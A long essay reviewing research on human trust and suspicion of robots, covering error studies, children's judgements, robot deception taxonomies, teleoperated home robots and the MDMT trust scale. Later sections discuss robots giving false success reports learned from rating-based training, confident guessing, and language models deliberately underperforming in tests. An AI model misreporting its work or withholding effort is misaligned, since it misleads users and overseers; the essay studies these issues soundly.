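Those measurements centred on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which monitors uncertainty and registers broken expectations, and the medial prefrontal cortex, which helps people work out what someone else intends. When the expressive Pepper made errors, both regions became more active, and their activity rose and fell together more closely. This closer coupling predicted higher oxytocin, which predicted lower trust, which in turn predicted that the robot had less influence over the man's decisions. The researchers found this whole chain only with the expressive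 robot.

Ayaz and colleagues conclude that expressive cues lead people to see a mistake as a social violation rather than a technical malfunction. The nods may explain part of this. A listener who nods and says "uh-huh" signals that they understand. If they then ask the speaker to repeat everything, or reply with something irrelevant, the earlier nods seem to have meant nothing. The motionless Pepper made the same conversational errors but had never signalled that it was following. In Hawley's terms, the expressive robot seemed to have taken on a commitment to listen, which it then failed to meet. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would account for people taking the same interruption more personally from the expressive robot.

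### Oxytocin, stress and suspicion

The rise in oxytocin surprised the researchers, who had expected a bonding hormone to fall when a partner disappoints. They now interpret it as a sign of vigilance. How well that interpretation fits depends partly on whether oxytocin rose with both robots, and the accounts differ on this too. Drexel University says it did, whereas Ayaz and colleagues describe the rise only for the expressive robot. Topoglu's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions*, links raised oxytocin to robot errors in general and extra prefrontal activity to the animated robot.

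These statements are compatible if oxytocin rose with both robots but was associated with lower trust mainly when the robot was expressive. The paper's abstract also emphasizes how strongly oxytocin and reduced trust were linked during expressive errors. If this is right, a rise in oxytocin alone would not show that a man was treating Pepper as a social partner, because it also occurred with the motionless robot.

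Stress could explain the oxytocin result in the Pepper experiment. *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels* reports that oxytocin fell in people who interacted with PARO, a robot made for stroking, and stayed level in a control group. People whose oxytocin fell lower were more willing to meet the robot again. The paper cites several studies in which stress raised oxytocin, and a review in which arriving in an unfamiliar laboratory did so. Unfamiliarity is an unlikely cause in the Pepper experiment, since it should have worn off by the third interaction, but a robot that keeps interrupting is also stressful. That is true whether or not the robot moves its arms, so stress explains less well why oxytocin and distrust were most strongly linked with the expressive robot.

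The researchers found the chain from brain to behaviour in exploratory analyses, which look for patterns a study was not set up to test. Each link is a correlation, and three saliva samples in a long session cannot show that the hormone changed before trust did. With about 25 men per robot, the study could have missed the same chain in the motionless group if it was weak there.

A further difficulty is that Pepper's errors always came in the last interaction of the main experiment, when the men may have been tired of the robot. Topoglu and colleagues ran further analyses with the order counterbalanced, so that errors did not always come last, and found small effects in the same direction. Order can matter in such experiments. In a separate four-day study in Topoglu's dissertation, people who had first worked with an error-free robot showed less prefrontal activity when they moved to a faulty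 one.

Prefrontal activity is also not a reliable sign of suspicion. Elsewhere in the same dissertation, it rose when a robot performed well in joint mental tasks and when physical tasks became harder. The medial region is more closely connected with thinking about minds. *Going Beyond the "Synthetic Method"* describes imaging studies in which this region responded less when people believed their opponent in a game was a robot rather than a human. So the men may well have been trying to work out what was going on in Pepper's "mind", but they could have done that without concluding that it meant them harm.

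Ayaz and colleagues write that oxytocin was tracking suspicion. Bobko and colleagues define suspicion more strictly, as including a perception of malicious intent, and a participant could rate Pepper low on trust and rapport without perceiving malice, simply because it was a tiresome partner. Pepper gained nothing from its errors, unlike the robots that cheated at games or celebrated a player's loss. Its errors were also rude social acts, such as interrupting, so the experiment leaves open whether gestures would make a purely mechanical failure, such as dropping a box of tablets, feel personal. The participants were all young men who met only one model of robot, and the sensor did not reach the deeper parts of the brain.

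Robohub's *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* (2016) reports an older study with a contrasting result. The study, of a robot assistant called BERT2, found that expressive, communicative behaviour was likely to make users trust a robot more, even if it made mistakes. Some users might lie to such a robot to spare its feelings. The two findings can both be right, because Pepper failed at conversation, which its gestures suggested it was good at, while an assistant that fumbles a physical task can still be good company.

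### A harmful story and an unchanged face

Hearing about a robot can affect how people see it before it makes any mistake in front of them. In *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces*, Maier, Leonhardt and colleagues (2025) showed 60 online participants photographs of 36 humanoid robots with roughly neutral expressions. Participants rated each expression on a seven-point scale from very negative to very positive, heard a short story about the robot and rated the same photograph again. In one neutral story the robot assembled warehouse orders, in a positive one it taught social skills to people with autism, and in a negative one it reported children to the secret police. Across participants, each face appeared equally often with each type of story.

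The stories changed how people saw the robots' faces. Before hearing them, people rated the three sets of robots alike. Afterwards, robots with a negative story scored 1.14 points lower for expression than those with a neutral one, and 3.42 points lower for trustworthiness. Positive stories raised the scores by only 0.17 and 0.37 points compared with neutral ones. Positive stories about helping people with autism did make the faces look friendlier than before, but neutral stories about packing boxes had nearly as large an effect, about half a point.

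None of the stories gave people much reason to doubt the robots' abilities. A robot that informs on children to the secret police, for example, may do so competently. The loss of trust therefore looks like moral distrust, based only on descriptions of the robots.

In a second experiment, 30 people also rated each robot's behaviour from mechanical (−50) to intentional (+50). Robots with negative stories scored almost 10 points higher than those with neutral stories, while positive stories made no significant difference. This fits Knobe's side-effect effect. But the average for all the robots was −7, and the reported differences imply an average of about −2 even for those with negative stories, so these stories moved people from leaning towards a mechanical explanation to being almost undecided.

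Scalp electrodes recorded these participants' brain activity as they looked at the faces. Robots with negative stories produced a larger response roughly 130 to 180 milliseconds after the face appeared, which reflects the visual processing of faces, and a larger later response, which reflects more deliberate evaluation. The negative stories did not change a fast emotional response that bad information about a human usually strengthens. Maier and colleagues infer that people literally see bad intentions in such a robot's face but react less emotionally than they would to a human's. They also allow that the early response may have been larger because a negative story makes a robot's face look more like a face.

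It seems unlikely that participants simply gave the ratings they thought the researchers wanted, because the effect tended to be strongest among those least aware of the hypothesis. However, the experimenters excluded five people who strongly doubted the stories, so the results apply to people who believed what they heard.

Someone who has heard bad things about a robot can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose the woman reads a credible report that her robot's maker hides failures, and raises her estimate of the chance that the robot is deceiving her from 1% to 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. That may be reasonable. But the robot's face now looks shifty to her, and she treats that look as new evidence, twice as likely if the robot is deceiving her as if it is not. Her odds rise to 2 to 9, or about 18%. This second increase is a mistake, because the face has not changed and looks shifty to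 her only because of the report.

### Whether children think robots err on purpose

Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom found in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* that children generally thought robots had mental lives, but increasingly denied them feelings and experiences as the children grew older. The youngest children might therefore be the most likely to think that a robot had made a mistake on purpose.

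An experiment by Stower, Kappas and Sommer suggests otherwise. In it, 111 children aged three to six watched online videos of a human and a robot naming familiar and new objects. If only one of them named the familiar objects correctly, the children preferred to learn new names from that one, and if both did, they leaned towards the robot. The children said that an unreliable human did things on purpose, but they did not say this of an unreliable robot.

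These children had lost confidence in the robot's words without suspecting its intentions, which is a fairly pure case of competence distrust. They also liked the robot and strongly favoured it over the human in their social judgements. They may have excused the robot because they liked it, though its novelty could have inflated that liking. PsyPost's *young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* adds that videos may not capture how children behave with a robot in the room.

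The children can't have excused the robot just because they didn't understand what it means to do something on purpose. Colle (2008) showed three- and five-year-olds videos of people performing the same action deliberately or by accident, such as pouring water and spilling it. The three-year-olds tended to call the accidents intentional, and the five-year-olds were better at telling the two apart. Small children therefore tend to see purpose in people's accidents, but may not do the same with machines.

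Young children may also fail to read a robot's signals as signs of a mind. *Preschoolers attribute preferences in response to human but not robot gaze* (Manzi, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 58 children aged three to five watched videos of a woman or a robot looking at one of two objects. The children inferred that the woman preferred the object she looked at, but drew no such conclusion about the robot. Adults given a similar task in an earlier study inferred a preference in both cases. If preschoolers infer little from a robot's gaze about what it wants, the eye contact that engaged the men in the laboratory study with Pepper might do little to make an error look deliberate to them. However, the robot in the videos could look at things only by turning its whole head, and livelier eyes might have led the children to infer a preference.

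Around school age, some children start to consider who made a robot when they judge its behaviour. In *Can a robot lie?*, Peretti, Manzi and colleagues (2023) asked five- and six-year-olds whether a human and a Nao robot were lying or mistaken. The children found mistakes harder to understand than lies, and they were reluctant to say the robot had lied. They judged its behaviour more leniently because they could attribute it to whoever had programmed it. Older children and those with a better grasp of intention did better at the task.

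People can excuse a robot's motives and still stop relying on it. Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, tested 120 children aged three to five in Singapore. The younger children still trusted a human who had named objects wrongly more than a robot that had done the same, while the older children distrusted both about equally.

Children and adults can also react differently when a robot admits to a trick. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) had 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults play an online word game with a recorded partner, either a woman or a Nao robot. In each of eight rounds, the partner suggested one of three names for an unfamiliar object, and the player then chose one. The partner was wrong in four rounds. After each wrong answer, the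 partner said it was a mistake, said the same and apologised, or pointed and said "haha I told you the wrong one".

By the seventh round, children were less likely to follow a partner who boasted of the trick than one who admitted a mistake. Only 7% chose the name the boastful woman suggested, well below the third expected from guessing, so they had evidently begun to avoid her answers. Children with the boastful robot did not choose its suggestions clearly less often than if they had been guessing, although the experiment found no reliable overall difference between human and robot partners.

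Adults recognised the malicious intent of the boastful partner too, but their choices did not differ reliably between the three kinds of response. Nothing of value depended on the answers, and a person with nothing to lose can follow a partner's suggestion without trusting the partner in Mayer and colleagues' sense. Recognising a trick may change behaviour more when people have something to lose.

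The link between trust and beliefs about the robot's mind also differed by age. Adults who thought Nao could think and could tell good from bad trusted it less, as did those who found it more humanlike. Children's trust was unrelated to such beliefs, but rose with the belief that the robot knew a lot of answers. Flanagan and colleagues asked about the robot's mind after the game, when it had already given four wrong answers. Adults who saw a mind in the robot may therefore have judged its errors more harshly, or some may have credited it with a mind because it had misled them.

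## Robot deception and the people behind the robot

A robot can mislead people whether or not it has a mind, so Danaher (2020), in *Robot Betrayal*, defines robot deception without requiring the robot to believe or intend anything. On this definition, a robot deceives when it gives a signal, such as a statement, gesture or feature of its appearance, that violates what people normally expect of such signals, usually by being false or misleading. The signal must also serve an ulterior end, either the robot's own or someone else's.

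The two explanations for the undelivered tablets differ in whether the false report served an ulterior end, which deception requires. A false report caused by a misread sensor is a mistake because it serves nobody's purpose, whereas one that the maker arranged to protect its record is a deception.

Danaher divides robot deception into three forms by what the signal is about. External state deception concerns the world outside the robot. A diagnostic robot that misled patients about their health to sell them unnecessary treatment would be an example, as would a delivery report designed to hide a failure. In superficial state deception, the robot seems to have a capacity or inner state it lacks, such as sympathy. In hidden state deception, it conceals a capacity it has. Danaher's main example is a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while filming them with a concealed camera.

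Danaher doubts that the superficial form is usually deception. Nobody can look into another person's mind, so people judge whether a partner loves them by how the partner behaves, and Danaher argues that they should judge robots by their behaviour too. On this view, a signal is misleading if it doesn't fit the rest of the robot's behaviour. Eyes painted on a blind robot are misleading because nothing else it does suggests that it can see. By this test, the expressive Pepper's nods of apparent understanding were misleading too.

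Sherry Turkle, a prominent critic of sociable robots, takes the opposite view, that "simulated feeling is never feeling". *RoboLeaks* (Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) reports a different criticism, made by Sætra, that people infer a robot's hidden states from its superficial ones, so the two forms of deception are inherently connected.

Danaher worries most about hidden state deception, which he calls betrayal. He draws on the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who contrasts thin relations, such as a market exchange, with thick ones, such as friendship, which carry duties of loyalty. In a typical betrayal, someone acts against a friend for the sake of a third party. A companion robot that secretly records its owner for a company would fit that pattern. Danaher acknowledges that this argument depends on the earlier one, because if a robot's friendliness is always fake, there is no friendship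 to betray. Someone who rejects the betrayal argument can still object to secret recording on privacy grounds.

### How people judge the three forms

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, tested whether ordinary people see these forms as deceptive. Each of 498 people read one of three short stories online. In one, a home care robot tells Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, that her husband will be home soon, although it knows he died about three years ago. In another, a robot housekeeper films a guest, Alex, in a rented holiday house without Alex's knowledge. In the third, a robot helping to carry a couch in a shop complains that it will be sore tomorrow, and a worried colleague, Anita, asks someone else to take its place.

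Participants rated how much they approved of the robot's behaviour and how deceptive it was. They also answered whether it was deceptive with yes, no or not sure.

| Story | Approval (−100 to 100) | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's husband (external state) | 22.7 | 62.4 | 93 of 169 |
| Secret filming (hidden state) | −74.6 | 78.3 | 117 of 161 |
| Sore robot (superficial state) | −39.3 | 60.4 | 92 of 166 |

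People disapproved most of the secret filming, which fits Danaher's ranking. But they found the robot's pretence of soreness about as deceptive as the lie to Maria, which counts against the view that such displays are usually not deception. Because researchers disagree about such cases, Rosero and colleagues had expected more people to answer "not sure" about the pretence of soreness than about the other stories, but about as many did.

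Each form of deception was represented by only one story, so the ratings partly reflect the details of that story. The lie to Maria spares her grief, while the filming doesn't benefit Alex. A care robot that lied to Maria about her health to sell her treatment would also commit external state deception, and few people would approve of it. The experiment therefore cannot show that people mind concealed capacities more than lies in general.

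Maria's story shows that people can recognise a deception without seeing ill will in it. More than half called the robot deceptive, but on average they approved of what it did. When asked how they would justify its behaviour, 98 of the 169 gave a reason such as preventing harm or sparing Maria's feelings, and only 10 said nothing could justify it. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the robot showed something like benevolence at the expense of integrity. Maria's daughter might be glad the robot lied and still be wary when it tells her that her mother has had a good day.

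Rosero and colleagues also asked whether anyone besides the robot had been deceptive. In the filming story, 111 of the 161 participants named the owner or manager of the house, while 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. The abstract nevertheless attributes this deception to "the designers", and *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Brewer Gillham, 2024) also mentions developers first. In each of the other stories, about three-quarters of participants blamed only the robot. Those who named someone else most often chose the programmer (36 people for Maria's story and 21 for the sore robot).

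The filming story does not identify who arranged the recording. Participants seem to have worked it out by considering who would want a film of the guests, much as rock-paper-scissors players considered who gained from a wrong move. Danaher recommends the same approach and names it after Cyrano de Bergerac, who in Rostand's play writes love letters for another man to sign. Roxane falls in love with the signer, not knowing that the letters express Cyrano's feelings. Someone who hears reassuring words from a robot can likewise ask whose purposes they serve.

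### Calling a robot a liar

When someone else is responsible, people may still blame the robot. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, gave 333 people in the United States a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist. Some read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that Ken was an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and does not want anyone to disturb her, but tells the guest she is not in the hotel. In one version this is false. In the other it is true, because the manager has gone out without Ken's knowledge.

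When the statement was false, 92% of participants said that Ken had lied, whether Ken was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said that the human had lied and 64% said that the robot had, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants blamed the robot as much as the human. When the statement was true, they were less likely to say that the robot intended to deceive than that the human did, but about three in four still said it of the robot.

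These results show that people will call a robot a liar once they know that it thinks one thing and says another. Participants knew this from Kneer's story, which described the robot's thoughts. The woman with the medicine robot has no such description, and she most needs to know whether any part of the robot registered the failed delivery before it announced success.

Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?*, put people in a position more like hers. Forty students each spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that a hidden person controlled. *Coding Manual for the Study* (2013), a later report from the same project, describes the procedure. Robovie shook hands, gave a lesson on bonsai trees, complimented the student and made a joke. It then kept score in a scavenger hunt with a $20 prize for finding seven items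 in two minutes. The researchers made the game easy enough that everyone could find more than seven, but Robovie always announced that the student had found only five.

Most students argued with the robot, Robovie, and some accused it of lying or cheating, according to Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm*. In interviews afterwards, 65% held Robovie at least somewhat morally accountable. On average, they held it less accountable than a human who did the same thing, but more accountable than a vending machine that failed to give change. With only 40 students, the 95% confidence interval for the 65% figure is about 50% to 78%.

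A human referee who miscounts through carelessness can be held accountable for the error without being suspected of cheating. Ackerman, in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots*, asks whether the students saw an intention to deceive or a malfunction for which a human was ultimately responsible, and the 65% figure does not show which. Live Science also reports that 63% said they could generally trust Robovie and that 78% would forgive it if it upset them. Many students therefore thought the robot had done something blameworthy without concluding that it was thoroughly dishonest.

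The accusations are still informative because Robovie only spoke, and players in the earlier experiment with Nico had mostly attributed false announcements to a malfunction and suspected cheating when the robot changed its hand. Robovie's false score cost the student $20, whereas Nico's false announcements lost players only a round of a game. Robovie also refused to change its score when students objected, telling one of them, according to Ackerman, "I'm sorry, but I never make mistakes like that". People who point out an honest mistake expect the other party to check, so Robovie's refusal may have made the error look deliberate. The experiment had no version in which Robovie accepted the objection, so it can't separate the effect of the refusal from the effect of losing the money.

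### Whether suspecting a robot is a confusion

Some critics would say that the students who called Robovie a liar were confused. Cameron, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Social Triad model of Human-Robot Interaction*, summarise an argument by Sharkey and Sharkey that robots have no intentions, because their behaviour only reflects what programmers have specified. Suspicion, as Bobko and colleagues define it, includes a perception of malicious intent, so suspecting a robot would be misguided if robots cannot intend anything.

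Some of Rosero and colleagues' participants made a similar point without prompting. When asked to justify the robot's behaviour, 14 people who read about Maria mentioned the robot's programming or its inability to deceive, as did 25 who read about the filming and 46 who read about the sore robot. The point came up most often when the robot pretended to feel sore, which also gave readers the most reason to think about what robots lack.

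Suspicion can also extend to the people behind the robot. Sharkey and Sharkey accept that people can be deceived by robots, but attribute the deception to the design, the programming and the circumstances, including the user's own willingness to play along. Researchers had scripted Robovie's false score, so the students who accused the robot were right that they were being deceived, but it was the researchers who were deceiving them.

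A machine can also mislead by design without having any intentions. If a dishonest butcher sets the scales to read 50 grams too high, a customer can reasonably suspect the scales themselves, because they will keep reading too high until someone resets them. The customer also has reason to expect errors in one direction, but would not if the scales were merely worn out. Similarly, Danaher's definition requires a deceptive signal to serve an end, but the robot that gives the signal need not have chosen that end.

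The case is harder when nobody chose the deception. Danaher notes that a sophisticated robot might learn to deceive as a means to some other goal. Suppose the medicine robot's maker trains it to earn high ratings from its owners, and owners give lower ratings on mornings when it admits a failure. Training could then favour false reports of success, even though nobody at the company wanted them. If the woman knew that the robot's reports tend to be false when the truth would be unwelcome, she would have reason to doubt them in those cases, without having to decide whether the robot "wants" good ratings.

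The objection does count against resenting the robot or holding it morally responsible. This can matter in practice because blaming a robot may protect the people who use it. Kneer warns that if people see robots as liars who deserve blame, they may judge the humans behind a deceptive marketing campaign too leniently. He reports that experiments with a colleague, Stuart, found such an effect. In Kneer's own hotel story, participants were asked only how much blame Ken deserved, so they could not blame the manager. Rosero and colleagues did ask about others, and most people named someone for the secret filming.

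Cameron and colleagues' account of trust adds a "deployer" to the usual pair of user and robot. The deployer is the person or organisation that the user holds responsible for the robot being there, such as the person who programmed it or a manager who brought it into a workplace. Each of the three can influence the other two. For example, a deployer decides what the robot may do, and the robot may send the deployer recordings of the user.

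Some researchers compare a social robot to a puppet, which an audience can treat as a character while knowing that someone else is responsible for what it does. This may explain why people who say that benevolence does not apply to robots still respond to a robot's apology. They can play along with the character while judging the person behind it. On this view, a user's trust in a robot's goodwill cannot exceed their trust in its deployer, and a robot's apology will seem insincere if the user distrusts whoever wrote it.

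Cameron and colleagues propose the triad in a short paper without an experiment. It implies that laboratory experiments could underestimate how readily people suspect robots elsewhere. Participants at a university usually trust the researchers to keep them safe, handle their data properly and let them leave, while a worker whose employer installs a robot may have no such trust in the employer.

The model is less clear when several people are behind the robot. The woman's daughter may have bought the medicine robot, a care agency may manage it and its maker may receive its data. The woman could trust her daughter completely but hardly trust the maker. Even then, she need not doubt everything the robot tells her, since the maker gains nothing from misreporting the weather. To know what to doubt, she has to identify whom she suspects and what they stand to gain.

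### Remote operators and hidden cameras

When a person steers a robot from a distance, the objection that robots lack intentions no longer applies, because the operator has them. 1X's humanoid home robot NEO works partly this way. According to the company's website, quoted by The NESS (2025), NEO "works autonomously by default" and owners can schedule a "1X Expert" for chores it does not know. But Fortune (2025) reports that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a test with a *Wall Street Journal* reporter. For complicated chores, a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the robot's body and sees through its cameras.

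1X planned to deliver NEO by the end of 2026. According to OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*, the company had not specified which functions would work without human help at launch. In October 2026, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра described NEO in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* as already on sale for $20,000 but controlled by an operator in a headset. Other makers take a similar approach. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that the Chinese company Unitree has told customers that most tasks will need remote operation to train its robots.

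An operator makes it harder to judge what the robot itself can do. If NEO folds a shirt neatly or drops a glass, the skill or clumsiness may be the operator's. Owners who don't know who was in control can learn little from either event about how the robot will perform alone. If a company let buyers believe the robot had folded the shirt by itself, that would be superficial state deception in Danaher's sense, because the robot would seem to have an ability it lacked.

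The operator is also someone new for the owner to trust or suspect. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that early buyers must agree to let employees see inside their homes through the robot's cameras, and quotes chief executive Bernt Børnich as saying, "If we don't have your data, we can't improve the product". Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* adds that owners schedule the sessions and can keep the robot out of parts of the home, and that the system might be able to blur people in the picture.

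These buyers can answer Danaher's question about whose purposes the robot serves. 1X tells them that the robot does their chores and also supplies the company with training data, so the cameras are not a hidden capacity to them. A buyer may still suspect that an operator looks at more than the chore requires, or be unsure whether anyone is watching at a given moment. The Robot Report argues that 1X would need to be upfront about when a person is in control.

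Unlike the owner, visitors have not agreed to let a remote operator see through the robot's cameras. A friend who comes to dinner may see only a machine clearing the table, much as Alex saw only a housekeeper, and not know that a stranger could be watching. The cameras and motors could also attract hackers, since anyone who broke into the remote connection might see what the operator sees. So even an owner who trusts 1X entirely may have reason to be suspicious of what the robot is doing.

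A robot's appearance is a poor guide to what it can sense. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) point out in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that a robot can close its eyes to signal that it isn't watching while still observing through cameras elsewhere on its body. They also doubt that telling people about such capacities is enough, because people respond socially to robots even when they know how the robots work. They cite Boxie, a robot from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that obtained a great deal of personal information because people found it "adorable and unthreatening". People can evidently suspect a robot too little, and feeling at ease with it doesn't show that it deserves their trust.

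### Guesses and withheld effort

There is another possible explanation for the woman's tablets if the robot speaks using a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. If she asks such a robot whether it has brought her tablets, it may guess "Yes, at eight o'clock" because that is a likely reply, without consulting any record from its gripper. She meant her question as a request to check, so the fluent answer sounds to her like the result of checking.

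A false guess of this kind is hard to classify as either a failure of ability or a deception. On the usual account, which Kneer sets out, a liar believes the statement is false and intends to deceive, and a guess need not involve either. But the guess isn't a breakdown like a jammed sensor, because the model is doing what it normally does. Isaac and Bridewell, whose work Danaher draws on, use a closer term, "bullshitting", which means showing a reckless disregard for the truth.

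Ordinary judgements may leave room for this category. When Ken's statement was false, the share of Kneer's participants who said he had lied was about ten percentage points higher than the share who thought he intended to deceive. Kneer reports a reviewer's suggestion that those who saw a lie but no intention to deceive took it for an "indifferent lie", told without any particular wish to mislead. The parallel is loose, because Ken thought the statement was false, whereas a guessing robot may have no information either way.

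Whether the guess is deception depends largely on the maker. If the company knows that its robot guesses, but leaves it sounding certain because confident robots sell better, the confident tone serves a hidden purpose. The woman then has reason to doubt both the robot's reports and the company's honesty. If the company has simply failed to notice the guessing, she has reason to doubt its competence, but not yet its motives.

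Holding down the box would not tell her whether the robot was guessing or hiding failures, because the robot would announce success every morning in either case. She could learn more by asking about something the maker has no stake in, such as which cup was on the breakfast table. A robot that guesses will probably invent answers about the cup too, but a maker who programmed it to hide failed deliveries would have no reason to make it do so. If the robot is right about everything except missed deliveries, concealment becomes more likely, although a dead sensor in the gripper would produce the same pattern.

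People can also mistake unwillingness for inability. A robot that says it can't open a bottle may be too weak, or its maker may have forbidden it to try. Børnich says NEO can't pick up things that are too heavy, hot or sharp, but an owner can't tell from the word "can't" which limits are physical and which are safety rules. The model controlling a robot might also deliberately underperform, as language models have in some tests, though those tests didn't involve robots.

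If the model controlling a robot held back in this way, the robot would just look clumsy to its owner. She might buy it a stronger gripper, which wouldn't help. In Danaher's terms, the robot would be hiding a capacity, so a person who judged it incapable would distrust it for the wrong reason.

One way to find out whether a robot is really incapable is to keep the physical task the same and change its purpose. A weak gripper should fail on two identical bottles regardless of their labels. If the robot opens the bottle marked as vitamins but repeatedly fails with the one marked as sleeping pills, weakness is not the explanation. The maker may have had a good reason to forbid opening the second bottle, but the robot should then say that it is not allowed to, because "I can't" misleads the owner about what it is able to do.

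## Measuring which kind of distrust a user has

An owner may stop relying on her robot because she finds it clumsy or because she believes it is misleading her. Researchers and manufacturers want to know which reason applies, but they usually give her a questionnaire and calculate a single trust score, which doesn't distinguish between the two.

Suppose Edith and Frank each own a medicine robot and rate it from 0 to 7 on sixteen qualities, eight about ability and reliability and eight about honesty and principle. Edith thinks her robot drops things but always admits it, so she gives it 2s for ability and reliability and 6s for honesty and principle. Frank thinks his robot is capable but doesn't believe what it tells him, so he gives the opposite scores. Both average 4. A manufacturer that saw only the averages would think the two shared a lukewarm opinion, and might send both of them a better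 gripper, which wouldn't address Frank's distrust.

Some published studies combine ratings in this way. *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports one overall figure from a questionnaire much like Edith and Frank's. People who worked with a robot gave it 3.87 on average, and people who worked with a human gave 3.31. On a simpler trust rating during the task, the human scored higher, 3.66 to 3.30. Perhaps people thought the robot more capable and the human more sincere, or the other way round, but we can't tell from the overall figure.

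Other researchers write their own questions. *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016) describes a scale for rating a robot guide's trustworthiness. It lists "incapable" and "incompetent" alongside "deceptive" and "misleading", so a visitor who thinks the guide is lost and one who thinks it is misleading them on purpose could both give it a poor score. Of the studies reviewed in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), 26.5% used custom questions, such as "How trustworthy did the robot appear to you?", and 20.6% used validated questionnaires.

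### The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) scores the two judgements separately. Malle and Ullman describe its development in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023). They started in 2017 with 62 words and phrases, such as "skilled" and "honest", and asked people whether each was closer to "capacity trust" (trust that an agent can complete a task) or "personal trust" (trust that it won't put you at risk). They expected two groups of words, but a statistical analysis of which words people rated alike suggested four, which they named capable, reliable, ethical and sincere.

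In another study, people sorted 32 of these trust words, along with five unrelated ones, into bins for the four qualities and a fifth bin marked "Other". For the words that best fitted each bin, 51% to 88% of people agreed on the placement. Malle and Ullman then kept four words for each quality, which gave the 16 items of version 1.

A sorting study for version 2 tested whether benevolence, the third of Mayer and colleagues' grounds for trust, should have its own subscale. Ninety-two people sorted 41 words into two to six unlabelled bins and could then name the bins. Although fewer bins would have meant less work, 74% used at least four. The most common names were "moral", "competent", "honest", "dependable" and "caring", so benevolence became a fifth subscale. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists the 20 resulting items.

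| Subscale | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable (performance) | reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent | reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent |
| Capable, renamed Competent (performance) | capable, skilled, competent, meticulous | competent, skilled, capable, meticulous |
| Ethical (moral) | ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity | ethical, principled, moral, has integrity |
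| Sincere, renamed Transparent (moral) | sincere, genuine, candid, authentic | transparent, genuine, sincere, candid |
| Benevolent (moral) | none | benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill |

*MDMT* (Ullman and Malle, 2019) gives the instructions for version 1. People rate each item from 0 ("Not at all") to 7 ("Very") or tick "Does Not Fit", which counts as a missing answer. The items appear in blocks of four, one from each subscale, so that similar words aren't next to each other. Each subscale score is the average of its four items. The score for capacity trust (the early name for performance trust) averages the eight reliable and capable items, and the score for moral trust averages the eight ethical and sincere ones. Edith therefore scores 2 for performance trust and 6 for moral trust, and Frank scores the reverse.

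An overall average is even less useful in version 2, which has eight performance items and twelve moral ones. If Edith and Frank gave the same 2s and 6s there, her average would be 4.4 and his 3.6, only because it has more moral items.

The "Does Not Fit" option can leave a moral trust score based on very few answers, because the instructions set no minimum. If Frank ticks it for six of the eight moral items in version 1 and gives 1 for "candid" and "genuine", his moral trust score is 1, based on two answers. Anyone reporting a moral score should therefore also report how many items people left out.

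Some rating terms can also mislead. An owner who believes the robot announces a delivery every morning, whether or not one has come, could reasonably call it predictable and consistent, so her certainty that it misleads her would raise its reliability score. She might also give a robot a low rating for "transparent" because it never explains what it is doing, even if she doesn't think it dishonest.

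### What the MDMT has yet to prove

The HRI Scale Database, a George Mason University website, publishes expert reviews of questionnaires for human-robot interaction (HRI), using a 13-point checklist. Version 1 of the MDMT meets eight of the points, according to its page *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)*. The reviewers found that the items give consistent results, but they found no report of a validity test, which would show that the items measure what they are supposed to. They give four examples of such tests. A predictive test checks whether scores forecast what people later do, and a concurrent test compares scores with an accepted measure taken at the same time. Convergent and discriminant tests check that scores correlate with related measures and not with unrelated ones.

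Version 2 meets only three of the 13 points in the HRI Scale Database's review. The reviewers again found no report of a validity test, nor of a further test of whether the items divide into the proposed groups. The score is low partly because the 2023 paper leaves most of the details to Ullman's dissertation. The reviewers also mark internal consistency as unreported, although the paper gives a range from the .70s to the .90s that covers both versions.

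The dissertation *Developing a Multi-Dimensional Model and Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (Ullman, 2021) includes a relevant test. People rated a robot or a human before and after receiving new information about them. How much each of the five subscale scores changed depended on the kind of information. Information about kindness, for example, changed the benevolence score more than it changed the others, and more than other kinds of information did. This is encouraging because all five scores would have moved together if the questionnaire measured only general liking or dislike.

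But people in the validation studies only read about robots. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that ratings of a sentence describing a robot's behaviour may not show how the measure works when someone deals with an actual robot. A sentence can state that a robot is unkind, whereas the woman with the undelivered tablets has to infer what the robot is like from a box and an announcement.

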